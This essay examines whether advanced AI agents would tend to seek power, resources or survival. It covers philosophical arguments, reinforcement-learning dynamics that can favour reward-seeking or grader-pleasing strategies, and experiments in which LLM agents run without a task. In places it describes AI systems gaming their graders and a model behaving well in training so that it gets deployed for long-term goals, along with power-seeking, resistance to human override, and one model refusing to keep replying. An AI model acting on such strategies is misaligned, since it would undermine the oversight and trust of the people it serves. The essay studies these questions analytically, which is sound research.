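The other bias is toward actions that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, can take only one, and knows in advance what they are. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favorite, so she usually waits. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' result about the fork.

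But keeping choices open is different from staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If Sia settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with a round of roulette. Getting rid of humans, like taking the safe option, might leave her with fewer decisions, since other people give us many of the choices we face.

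Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources, and concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false". If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the store as soon as possible, upgrading herself first would just delay the milk. A defender might say that improvements would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this too assumes something about her desires.

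The weakest part of this argument is probably the assumption that we can't infer anything about how much Sia likes one outcome from how much she likes another. Most recognizable goals don't fit that assumption. An agent that wants paperclips will like a world with 1,001 of them about as much as an otherwise identical world with 1,000, and will like a world with a billion much more. More steel helps such an agent in a wide range of situations. The case for convergence is therefore strongest for agents with orderly, open-ended goals about the outside world. Defending convergence this way assumes much of what the convergence argument was meant to show, but the assumption may be true of the systems that people build.

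Another defense, *The Veto Variable* (2026), tries to avoid assumptions about goals. It argues that the human ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. It derives this from premises about persistence, not from probabilities over goals, so Gallow's criticism of random desires doesn't affect it. But it concedes that the size of the effect is an open question, and a disadvantage that is always present may be too small to act on. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as a conditional claim and holds that Gallow and other critics have changed what defenders need to show by experiment but have not removed the concern.

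### Agents close to absolute power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis against Thorstad and Gallow. Tarsney also considers an agent with random goals, but makes weaker assumptions about them: swapping the values of any outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, no pattern of values can be ruled out in advance, and the agent doesn't value everything equally. The last assumption excludes a machine with no motive, which Tarsney doesn't count as an agent.

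Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, though it may not care about the extra option. If a position would let the agent do at least a little better whatever it wanted, the agent is practically certain to choose it, even at a small risk of something bad. A large supply of money or computing power might come close to giving an agent that kind of advantage.

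Tarsney uses the same idea to support the claim about survival. A dead agent's only option is to do nothing. If a living agent could produce the same result by doing nothing, then surviving adds options without removing any. So even an agent that planned to be inert would lose nothing by staying alive. Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealization, because it assumes the agent doesn't care whether it is dead or merely idle. Gallow's Sia might care a great deal, which is largely why the two philosophers reach different conclusions.

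Most real choices involve giving up some options to get others, and then it may be impossible to rank them by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one of them three times as likely as each of the rest. Here is how two agents would value these positions:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Triple the odds of one outcome |
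|---|---|---|
| Hates one outcome (0) and likes the rest (1) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Likes one outcome (1) and cares for none of the rest (0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Agents that are easy to please want protection from the worst outcome, while those that are hard to please want a better chance of the best. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position by power could predict what random agents would choose, unless we knew more about how they got their goals. Tarsney thereby concedes a good deal to Thorstad and Gallow.

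The problem disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With that power, it would not have to choose between avoiding the worst and getting the best. No position could be better, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in what an agent can do make only small changes in how much it values its position. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of controlling almost everything than for agents with ordinary prospects.

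Even then, if the agent was already doing well, it might leave the world alone until it was almost sure to win, like the AI whose developers gave it the reward it wanted. Tarsney expects us to learn relatively little from convergence in a world with many powerful agents, where nobody could hope for complete control and trying to take it would be dangerous.

Tarsney leaves open how far one agent's power has to come at the expense of others. Some friends ordering a pizza might all want mushrooms and green peppers, but be so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them then has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken it from anyone. An AI could have this kind of power over people who would go along with whatever it wanted. If they wanted something else and refused to give way, it could gain more power over the outcome only by reducing theirs.

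## Would training and competition weed out systems that do nothing?

Gallow and Tarsney asked what an agent with random goals would do, but developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. They train a system for some purpose, test it, and keep it only if it is useful. A machine that never did anything would probably be discarded. But a useful machine doesn't have to be an agent, and several researchers have proposed very capable systems that would only answer questions or do one limited job at a time.

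### Leaving the acting to people

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, described such a system in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organization now called MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he can. It works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky called a system like Google Maps a "tool AI" and argued that even an extremely intelligent system could work this way.

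A tool AI, like a calculator, does nothing when nobody is using it, but its advice could still be dangerous. Yudkowsky argued in reply to Karnofsky that if a plan is too complicated for anyone to check, having a person carry it out is not much safer than having the machine do it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed replacing the single superintelligent machine with a large collection of AI services. Each would do a limited task, such as designing a part or checking another service's design, with limited resources and time. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services. AI could therefore improve AI without any one system having the goal of improving itself.

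The most detailed recent proposal is the "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives a 70 percent probability to a theory on which a drug has a 90 percent chance of working, and 30 percent to a theory on which the chance is 20 percent. It would then answer that the drug has a

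0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

chance of working. Its training would reward it for explaining the data well, and not for pleasing anyone or for bringing anything about.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI both for research and as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Their paper is a research plan, and in June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build a Scientist AI.

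All three proposals depend on people continuing to use the system as its designers intended. Anyone with access to a good enough predictor could ask it which action would be most likely to earn a billion dollars, carry out that action automatically, and ask again. The predictor would then be part of an agent, even though it still had no goals of its own.

### Why developers build agents anyway

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents, partly because a tool has to wait for a person. If a job has 100 steps, and an AI needs one second for each step and a person needs a minute to approve it, the job takes about 102 minutes, compared with less than two for an agent working alone.

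A fast agent isn't much use if it makes too many mistakes. If it had a 1 percent chance of ruining a 100-step job at each step, it would succeed only about 37 percent of the time, and many customers would prefer to approve the steps themselves. With a 0.1 percent chance, it would succeed about 90 percent of the time. The commercial case for agents therefore gets stronger as they become more reliable.

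Gwern also argues that agents will be better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and when to stop will learn more from the same resources than one that can't. This is plausible, but these choices are about the system's own computation, and a system could make them well without wanting to change anything in the outside world.

The market has mostly gone the way Gwern expected. In early 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on its own, and Anthropic released Claude Code, which writes and runs programs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. In March 2025 it reported that the best agent could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a person an hour, and that the task length agents could handle at that success rate had been doubling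 roughly every seven months. In February 2026 it estimated that length at more than ten hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide margin of error.

These developments count against one of the futures Katja Grace described in her 2022 list of counterarguments, published by AI Impacts. In that future, most demand would be for systems like the early GPT models and the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Grace also suggested, more modestly, that customers want a system that can work out for itself how to achieve an objective, but not necessarily one that will do anything to achieve it. The spread of agents has not refuted this suggestion. Employers, similarly, often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

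If maximizers tend to do things their users didn't want, the most profitable system will be less single-minded than a maximizer. Grace expects that system to still be more agentic than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Commercial pressure therefore discourages both idleness and some of the behavior that people fear most.

### Does consistency turn an agent into a maximizer?

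Some people argue that an agent would become more single-minded even if its developers didn't want it to, because an agent with inconsistent preferences will keep losing things it values. This is usually called the coherence argument, and Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is one of the standard presentations of it.

Suppose an AI prefers paperclips to staples, staples to pins, and pins to paperclips, and will pay a cent each time to swap something for what it prefers. It starts with a box of paperclips and pays a cent to swap it for pins, another to swap the pins for staples, and a third to swap the staples for paperclips. It now has what it started with and is three cents poorer. Anyone who noticed could repeat these trades until the AI had no money left.

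A capable AI would presumably get rid of preferences like these. Mathematicians have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions will behave as if it were maximizing expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. According to the coherence argument, advanced AI will behave this way too. Proponents usually go on to suggest that such an AI will pursue its goals in the outside world.

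Shah objected in 2018 that the last step doesn't follow, because any behavior at all maximizes some utility function. One of his examples was a robot that just twitches. We can say that it gives a utility of 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does, and 0 to every other. The same trick works for a machine that does nothing:

U(history) = 1 if the machine never acts, and 0 otherwise.

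This machine is perfectly consistent, and because it never agrees to a trade, nobody could exploit it as they exploited the paperclip trader. Coherence is consistent with any behavior, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out.

Shah's objection is correct, but the utility functions in these examples are peculiar because they depend only on the machine's own movements, not on their effects. Shah accepts that the argument would work for an AI that already cared about fairly simple outcomes in the world, but then the goals are assumed rather than derived from the mathematics.

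*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* tries to distinguish real goals from artificial ones by asking whether describing a system by its goal gives a shorter way to predict its behavior. The short description "it tries to win at chess" predicts a great deal about a chess program. A utility function for the twitching robot would have to list every twitch, so it would be no shorter than describing the behavior directly. By this standard, a machine that never acts has no real goal, since no description of a goal would predict its behavior more briefly than "it does nothing".

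In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends a weaker conclusion than the one Shah attacked. Even if consistency doesn't logically require goals, the disadvantages of inconsistency might still push a system toward having them. A system that cares at least a little about some outcomes has a reason to remove any inconsistency that makes those outcomes harder to achieve.

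By 2022, Grace was less sure how much effect this pressure would have. Suppose a creature prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its choices imply oranges are both better and worse than pears, so it decides to like the two equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas are now as good as pears, and pears are still better than apples, so the creature is as inconsistent as before. Grace thinks most attempts at self-correction would probably go better than this. But how fast they would change a given system, and how much change would make it dangerous, are empirical questions.

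The philosopher Adam Bales criticizes the coherence argument in more detail. Harris's *Summary*, an outline of Bales's paper, lists three claims that would together let us predict what AI will do: that it will avoid being exploited, that this means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict the behavior of agents that maximize expected utility. Bales finds problems with each.

The second claim fails because of a condition called continuity. Suppose an AI prefers a cure for cancer to the present situation, and the present situation to a nuclear war. Continuity requires that it accept some risk of war, however tiny, for an almost certain cure. An AI that refused every such gamble would pay a cent to remove a 10 percent risk of war, and the same cent to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. This may be unwise, but no sequence of trades is guaranteed to leave the AI worse off. Bales imagines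 an AI that considers the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad and will therefore pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it.

An agent that violated continuity might do very little. If every action carried some tiny risk of the one outcome it couldn't tolerate, and doing nothing carried none, it would never act. In practice, doing nothing usually carries some risk of that outcome too, and the agent might then devote all its efforts to reducing that risk.

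The usual argument that AI will avoid exploitation is that developers will work hard to make it competent. Bales is not convinced, because an inconsistency harms an AI only if circumstances expose it, and finding and removing every inconsistency might take more computing power than it saved. Even if an AI did maximize expected utility, we could not predict its behavior without knowing its utility function. Bales concludes that it may be more useful to ask what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop than to look for the right formal model of how it makes decisions.

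### Systems that only lean toward an outcome

No physical machine can calculate the best possible action in every situation, so Grace calls every real system that pushes toward a goal a pseudo-agent, and places pseudo-agents on a rough spectrum. An ordinary thermostat is at one end. A better one might also open and close the windows. A thermostat far along the spectrum might renovate the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees.

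A system can be very useful near the beginning of this spectrum. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on an enormous number of rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen rules, it would reliably keep the house tidy. It wouldn't look for new ways to tidy houses, because nothing in it compares them. It would also have no tendency to become more consistent, unless one of its rules happened to require it. In a field, where none of its rules applied, it would probably stand still.

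Grace suspected in 2022 that machine learning produced systems more like this robot than like a maximizer, but added that present systems were not the real concern. Her alternative picture of a world with advanced AI includes systems that behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable. They forecast sales and make strategic plans, but they don't invent a technology for controlling shoppers' brains, because the behavior they learned doesn't include that. Most people would call such a system an agent, and it is certainly not inert. Its limits come from what it learned, not from laziness, so the objection that a lazy AI would build a harder-working one doesn't directly apply.

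### What training does to an idle strategy

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of reinforcement learning, in which a system is a mixture of several strategies and training changes how often it uses each one. Let w be the share of the time that it uses a strategy, r the average reward that the strategy earns, and R̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. Each strategy also has a number η, which determines its share. During training this number changes at the rate

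dη/dt = w(r − R̄).

A strategy that earns more than the average therefore gains ground, and one that earns less loses it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system learning to write programs starts with three strategies:

| Strategy | Share | Reward | Rate of change of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work from habit | 60% | 1 | +0.18 |
| Work out what the grader wants, then do that | 10% | 1 | +0.03 |
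| Do nothing | 30% | 0 | −0.21 |

Doing nothing is the only strategy that training makes less likely, and training will keep making it less likely for as long as the system uses it at all. This is the main reason to expect systems trained on tasks to do them.

The same formula shows when training would fail to remove idleness. If every attempt at a task fails and receives 0, the same as doing nothing, then r equals R̄ for every strategy and training changes nothing. If failure receives less than doing nothing, training can favor idleness. Suppose a system succeeds 30 percent of the time, and receives 1 for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for doing nothing. Trying is then worth −0.4 on average, so the system is trained to do nothing. Developers would normally notice this and change the reward or start with easier tasks.

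Training strengthens the habit six times as fast as the strategy of pleasing the grader because the system uses it six times as often, although both earn the same reward. The system's initial behavior can therefore matter a great deal. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer effect. Training can't reinforce a strategy that the system never tries. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that, for this reason, many current models finish training without learning certain ways of cheating that would have earned them more reward.

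### What varied training favors

Even if systems that do nothing lose out, it still matters which active strategy wins. A system trained on one kind of task could manage with habits that work only for that task, but one trained on thousands of kinds might do better with a more general strategy, such as working out what the grader wants.

*Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical model in which a system attempts each task either by reasoning about how to get a high reward or by using skills specific to the task. Each approach improves with use, and practice on one task also helps with similar tasks. On a single task, reasoning about reward wins if it starts out more effective and the task-specific skills don't improve quickly enough to catch up. It can also win from an equal start if it improves faster.

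Adding more kinds of task usually helps the general approach of reasoning about reward. Suppose developers spread 10,000 practice runs over 10 kinds of task. The skills specific to each kind then get up to 1,000 runs of practice. If the developers use 5,000 kinds instead, those skills get only two runs each, but a system that reasons about reward can practice that reasoning on all 10,000. In the model, reasoning about reward can prevail even if it is very rare at the start, so long as the training is varied enough. If it starts out ten times rarer, developers need about ten times as many kinds of task.

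The model assumes that improving a task's specific skills doesn't help a system that also reasons about reward. The post acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic. One reader objected that reasoning about reward takes effort and might add little for a system that needs the specific skills anyway. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic is useful for many tasks, but nobody would call it reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore produce a system with broad skills and no particular interest in its reward.

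Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how much each of several training pressures contributes when a trait becomes more common, and tests it on a range of models and training methods. The framework predicts that making training more varied without using more computing power will favor strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

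So far the evidence from particular models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided with its grader more as training went on, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, ran the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

### Behavior that training never scores

A strategy of doing nothing during a task will usually disappear, but it doesn't follow that a system will be active when it has no task. In one version of the mixture model, a trait's share p of the system's behavior changes at the rate

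dp/dt = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀),

where R₁ is the average reward when the system shows the trait and R₀ the average when it doesn't. Suppose the trait is looking for something to do after the work is finished. If training always stops when the work is finished, the trait never affects the reward. R₁ then equals R₀, and training neither strengthens the trait nor removes it.

Systems with identical records in training can behave very differently afterward. *The behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motive that could all earn the maximum reward. A system might want reward or something closely tied to it. It might want something in the distant future, such as paperclips, and do well in training so that developers will deploy it. Or it might have several narrower motives, each operating only in certain situations.

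Without a task, the patchwork might do nothing, because none of its motives would apply. The system that wanted reward might look for someone to please, or wait for the next task. The one that wanted paperclips would still have a reason to act. The post gives several reasons to expect one kind of system over another, but they conflict. There are many possible long-term goals, which favors systems like the one that wanted paperclips, while narrow habits are quicker to use, which favors the patchwork. The post also argues that a patchwork handles new situations badly, so varied training should gradually replace it with something more general.

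As in Turner's example of the red object, training can also strengthen a trait that accompanies whatever earns the reward. If persistent systems earned more reward than others and also tended to keep working after finishing a task, training would make that tendency more common without rewarding it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that effects like this can be large and beneficial. They trained models to show good traits in a set of realistic situations, and the models also behaved better on dozens of tests in areas the training hadn't covered.

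Developers could test what systems do without a task and reject the ones they didn't like. But running a large model costs money, and few customers would pay for one with nothing to do, so there is little commercial pressure on how models behave without a task.

Competition between AIs might affect their goals more directly. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AI might rewrite its own utility function to bargain better, like Bostrom's agent that comes to value keeping its promises. This works only if other agents can partly see its utility function. Miller and colleagues think strong competition might lead AIs with very different goals to adopt almost the same utility function. If they are right, an AI that cared only about its own thoughts, but had to bargain with others for computing power, might not keep that goal.

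### The silent sky

Some people find evidence for self-absorbed minds in astronomy. The galaxy is old enough for a civilization to have spread across it many times over, but astronomers have seen no sign of one. If intelligent beings usually build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps those machines usually lose interest in the outside world.

The futurist John Smart developed a version of this idea in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). Human technology has tended to do more with less space, time, energy and matter. Smart expects every advanced civilization to follow this trend toward ever smaller and denser computers, until it lives in something like a black hole and would seem, from the outside, to have vanished. If he is right, the radio signals that leak from young civilizations should always stop when those civilizations turn inward, which astronomers could in principle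 check.

Smart's civilizations would be extremely busy, so they are self-absorbed rather than inert. It is unclear why efficiency would make them lose interest in the outside world. A civilization with one very dense computer could calculate twice as much with a second, and asteroids or hostile neighbors might threaten both machines. An AI guarding its own reward has the same reasons to pay attention to the outside world.

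The usual objection to the hypothesis that advanced civilizations turn inward is that it explains a silent sky only if practically all of them do so. Suppose there have been 1,000 advanced civilizations within view, and each independently had a 99 percent chance of turning inward. The chance that all of them did is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Even if each had a 99.9 percent chance, the chance of a silent sky would be only 37 percent. The same problem arises within a civilization. If most of its members withdrew into private worlds but a few preferred to settle other planets, others would eventually see the settlers' descendants.

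Smart answers that turning inward is a law of development with no exceptions, much as every healthy embryo of a species grows into the same kind of body. If so, civilizations would not be independent of one another. But an embryo follows instructions that natural selection has refined over many generations, and civilizations have no comparable history. A trend in one civilization's technology is weak evidence for a law that applies to all others.

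Another possible answer is that the exceptions exist but we can't see them yet. Suppose a civilization 100 million light-years away began to expand at 99 percent of the speed of light. We would see nothing unusual for the first 100 million years, until light from the expansion reached us, and the settlers would arrive only about a million years later. Robin Hanson and colleagues argued in 2021 that expanding civilizations may be hidden from us in this way. This weakens the objection to Smart, but it also weakens the evidence for his hypothesis, because the sky would look silent even if many civilizations were expanding.

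Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilizations might be asleep, waiting for the universe to cool. A computer uses less energy per calculation in colder surroundings, so a civilization that waited might eventually do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy. That would be a good reason to do almost nothing for a very long time. But stars would meanwhile burn the fuel the civilization was saving, and rivals might take it. A careful civilization would want to prevent both, and we might be able to see it doing so. Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting would not bring the promised gain.

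The simplest explanation for the silent sky may be that nobody is there. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord calculated in 2018 that, given how little we know about the origin of life and intelligence, there is a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Suppose, with invented figures, that before looking at the sky we gave a 50 percent probability to being alone, 40 percent to many civilizations that expand visibly, and 10 percent to many that turn inward. A silent sky rules out the civilizations that expand visibly. The probability that civilizations turn inward then rises to about 17 percent, and the probability that we are alone rises to about 83 percent.

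## What do current AI systems do when nobody gives them a task?

Training tends to remove idleness during a task but has much less influence on what a system does when it has no task. Since 2025, several groups have studied this with task-free runs, in which they leave an AI system running without a task and record what it does.

A language model produces text only when a program sends it something to respond to, and it stops once it has responded. To see what a model does when left alone, researchers therefore have to write a program that keeps prompting it. They also have to decide what the prompts say, what the model can remember and which tools it has, and these choices can affect the results.

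### Keeping a model going

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models in a loop. Each time a model finished a response, a program started it again with everything it had written so far, including a note to itself about what to do next. The model's only tools let it store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and none of the 18 runs was idle.

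The instructions discouraged idleness, though. They told the model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted, but also that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to "proactively choose what to explore". A model that follows instructions would explore, so in a sense these runs did have a task.

In *Is this machine playing?*, an MIT study, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put AI agents on a simulated island for 30 hours. Whenever an agent ended its turn, the program automatically replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Even with these reminders, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops in which they did nothing. Restarting each agent every hour with only its notes reduced the problem, but some agents still took breaks. One built a spiral galaxy out of blocks, wrote that it was "Resting on the edge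 of my galaxy", and answered the next few reminders with a single period.

Cloos and colleagues conclude that their agents "did not simply wait". That is true of the runs they report, but they had already taken steps to prevent waiting. An agent with a strong goal of its own, like a robot that wants cans, wouldn't need anyone to keep telling it to continue. But the idling may have had little to do with motives, since language models often handle very long records badly and clearing the record every hour helped.

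*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these experiments, had a similar problem. It ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using a timer to wake them. At first the timer went off every five minutes, and the first agent spent most of its daily budget waking up during the night and going back to sleep.

### Projects and self-examination

Szeider sorted the 18 runs by what the agent spent its time on:

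| Model | Built a project | Experimented on itself | Reflected on its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One of the o3 projects extended an algorithm that finds short paths through networks by simulating the scent ants use to mark good routes. The agent added a second scent that marks bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It had no way of running the program, so it traced through the code by hand and found four bugs.

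A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behavior. It predicted that it would begin the next cycle by writing to the operator about predictability, but it began by rereading its notes about itself. It called the failure a "fascinating result". An Opus agent started with the puzzle of whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship, and applied it to its own identity. It then moved on to theories of consciousness, and finally to the idea that its conversation with the operator mattered more because it would end.

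In 11 of the 18 runs, the agent was mostly self-absorbed, but Szeider had given the agents little else to act on. They could write, remember and talk to one person, and they could affect things outside the program only through that person's replies.

The operator's replies sometimes steered the runs. The Opus agent reached its conclusion about endings after the operator mentioned being mortal. The operator also told the Gemini agent that the purpose of the run was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini, the three models that never built a project, averaged between five and eight messages to the operator per run, while the other three averaged fewer than three. The operator's answers may have encouraged introspection, or introspective agents may have had more questions.

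Szeider describes GPT-5, o3 and Opus as completely consistent because each did the same kind of thing in all three of its runs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Szeider kept the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, at 0.2 or below for every model. At such low settings, runs that start from the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Grok still did something different each time at a temperature of 0, so the setting doesn't fully explain the consistency.

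Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation for the introspection is that the models learned from text written by humans, and does not claim that they are self-aware. In a further test that supports this caution, each model read the records of all 18 runs and rated the agent's conscious experience from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the GPT-5 agents an average of 7.3, while GPT-5 gave them 1. The raters agreed so little (a correlation of 0.23) that the ratings are better evidence about the raters than about the agents.

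### Two copies of the same model

Another way to leave a model without a task is to connect it to a copy of itself and let the two talk. Anthropic did this in 2025 while assessing Claude Opus 4, and found what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a pattern that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

The researcher who set up the conversations recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that in nearly all of them, the copies began discussing consciousness and philosophy almost immediately, moved on to escalating gratitude, and ended in something like bliss. One transcript quoted in the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* ends with the copies exchanging "Namaste" and descriptions of perfect stillness. Anthropic's report, as quoted by Nautilus, called the pattern remarkably strong and unexpected, and said it "emerged without intentional training".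 The pattern also appeared in other Claude models and other kinds of test.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on a larger range of models for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organizations. It ran 200 conversations for each model. Each began with some version of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context" and lasted 30 turns. The endings differed a good deal between models:

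| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

According to the forum post, close to 100 percent of conversations between copies of Claude 4 reached the bliss state. The figure for Opus 4.1 is much lower, but the model is slightly later and the figure may reflect a stricter definition. The bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward.

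The topics also changed. Consciousness dominated 72 percent of the conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but fewer than 5 percent of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The newer models were more self-absorbed than this drop suggests. Half of the Mythos Preview conversations centered on uncertainty, mostly about the copies' own experience. Opus 4.6 talked most often about whether the exchange was a performance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about the conversation itself.

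Some pairs invented something to do, but these activities faded within a few turns. Two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together about questions that lead only to more questions, then exchanged a long series of goodbyes. One promised to let the other have the last word but replied to the next message with a picture of a turtle. Anthropic observed the same lack of direction in every model it tested.

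It is unclear whether newer models behave the same way. Neither Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 nor its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists a section on such conversations.

### Why did the conversations turn spiritual?

The writer Scott Alexander suggested in 2025 that the copies were amplifying a small bias. To use invented figures, if each message were 10 percent more effusive than the one it answers, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 turns. A person talking to a model replies in their own tone, so the bias has less chance to build up.

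Amplification would explain why the copies drifted, but not why they drifted toward bliss. Alexander's answer was that Anthropic trains Claude to be friendly, open-minded and compassionate, and that a character like this has a slight tendency to talk about consciousness and spirituality. Newer models still drifted, but toward emoji or endless goodbyes, which fits this explanation fairly well. Changes in training between the generations were enough to remove the bliss, even if nobody had deliberately put it there.

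It is also possible that Claude has experiences and was expressing real contentment. The transcripts don't rule this out, but they would look much the same if it were false. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, Opus 4.5 used 0.2 and Mythos Preview used 37. Differences this large between closely related models look more like changes in style than in preferences. Anthropic is unsure whether these patterns are personalities or "trained stylistic tendencies".

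The experiment's design probably explains some of the endings. The copies had to keep replying for 30 turns and had no way to leave. Copies of Mythos Preview complained that they couldn't finish, and this was true, because every goodbye prompted another reply.

Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that this kind of escalation doesn't require a second copy. A simulated or bored user typed only "hi", over and over. Mythos Preview was confused for about seven turns. It then entertained itself, usually with a story that grew more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. In one story, 11 animals went on a quest to defeat a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji. The user's messages added nothing to the story, so the model must have been building on its own earlier replies.

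Older models reacted differently to the same treatment. Claude Opus 4 offered a fun fact about each number as the count of greetings rose. Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned the user that it would stop answering, and then wrote only "[No response]". That is about as close as any of these models came to deliberate inaction, and it was a reaction to repeated greetings.

### A world to act on

The MIT researchers gave their agents much more to do. Each of the thirteen agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, had its own island with hills and platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received written descriptions of where everything was, and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Everything on the island returned to its original position every hour, but the agents could keep notes.

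The AI systems built towers, climbed, drew pictures on the ground with the cubes and invented sports. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. Another arranged eight cubes around a monument and tried to hop all the way around without touching the ground. A third announced a record of 50 juggling cycles, then checked its data and found that the cube had never really left its hands. It canceled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

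These agents acted on objects outside themselves, unlike most of Szeider's, which were self-absorbed. But they didn't settle on one aim and pursue it indefinitely. Cloos and colleagues argue that the behavior has several features that scholars associate with play, such as self-imposed rules, make-believe, and goals that the player isn't strongly committed to. They leave open whether the agents enjoyed it.

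The play also made the agents more capable. After the 30 hours, the researchers gave the agents four assigned tasks and compared them with 13 agents new to the island. One task was to build as many five-cube towers as possible. The island starts with enough cubes for only two, but a hard enough impact from the rock creates more. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the 13 new ones. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. They did no better at building a single tall tower.

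The improvement came from the agents' notes, since the underlying model never changed. When the researchers erased every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes, the number of towers it typically built fell from six to two. Six agents had discovered that an object thrown during a jump goes much higher. The researchers hadn't known this was possible, because another AI had added the effect while writing the simulator's code. The notes could also do harm, as when one agent wrote down that jumping was useless for climbing and spent most of its 30 hours drawing pictures on the ground.

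An agent can therefore acquire useful skills without seeking them as an instrumental goal. The island agents improved their skills while playing bowling, before anyone gave them a task that required those skills.

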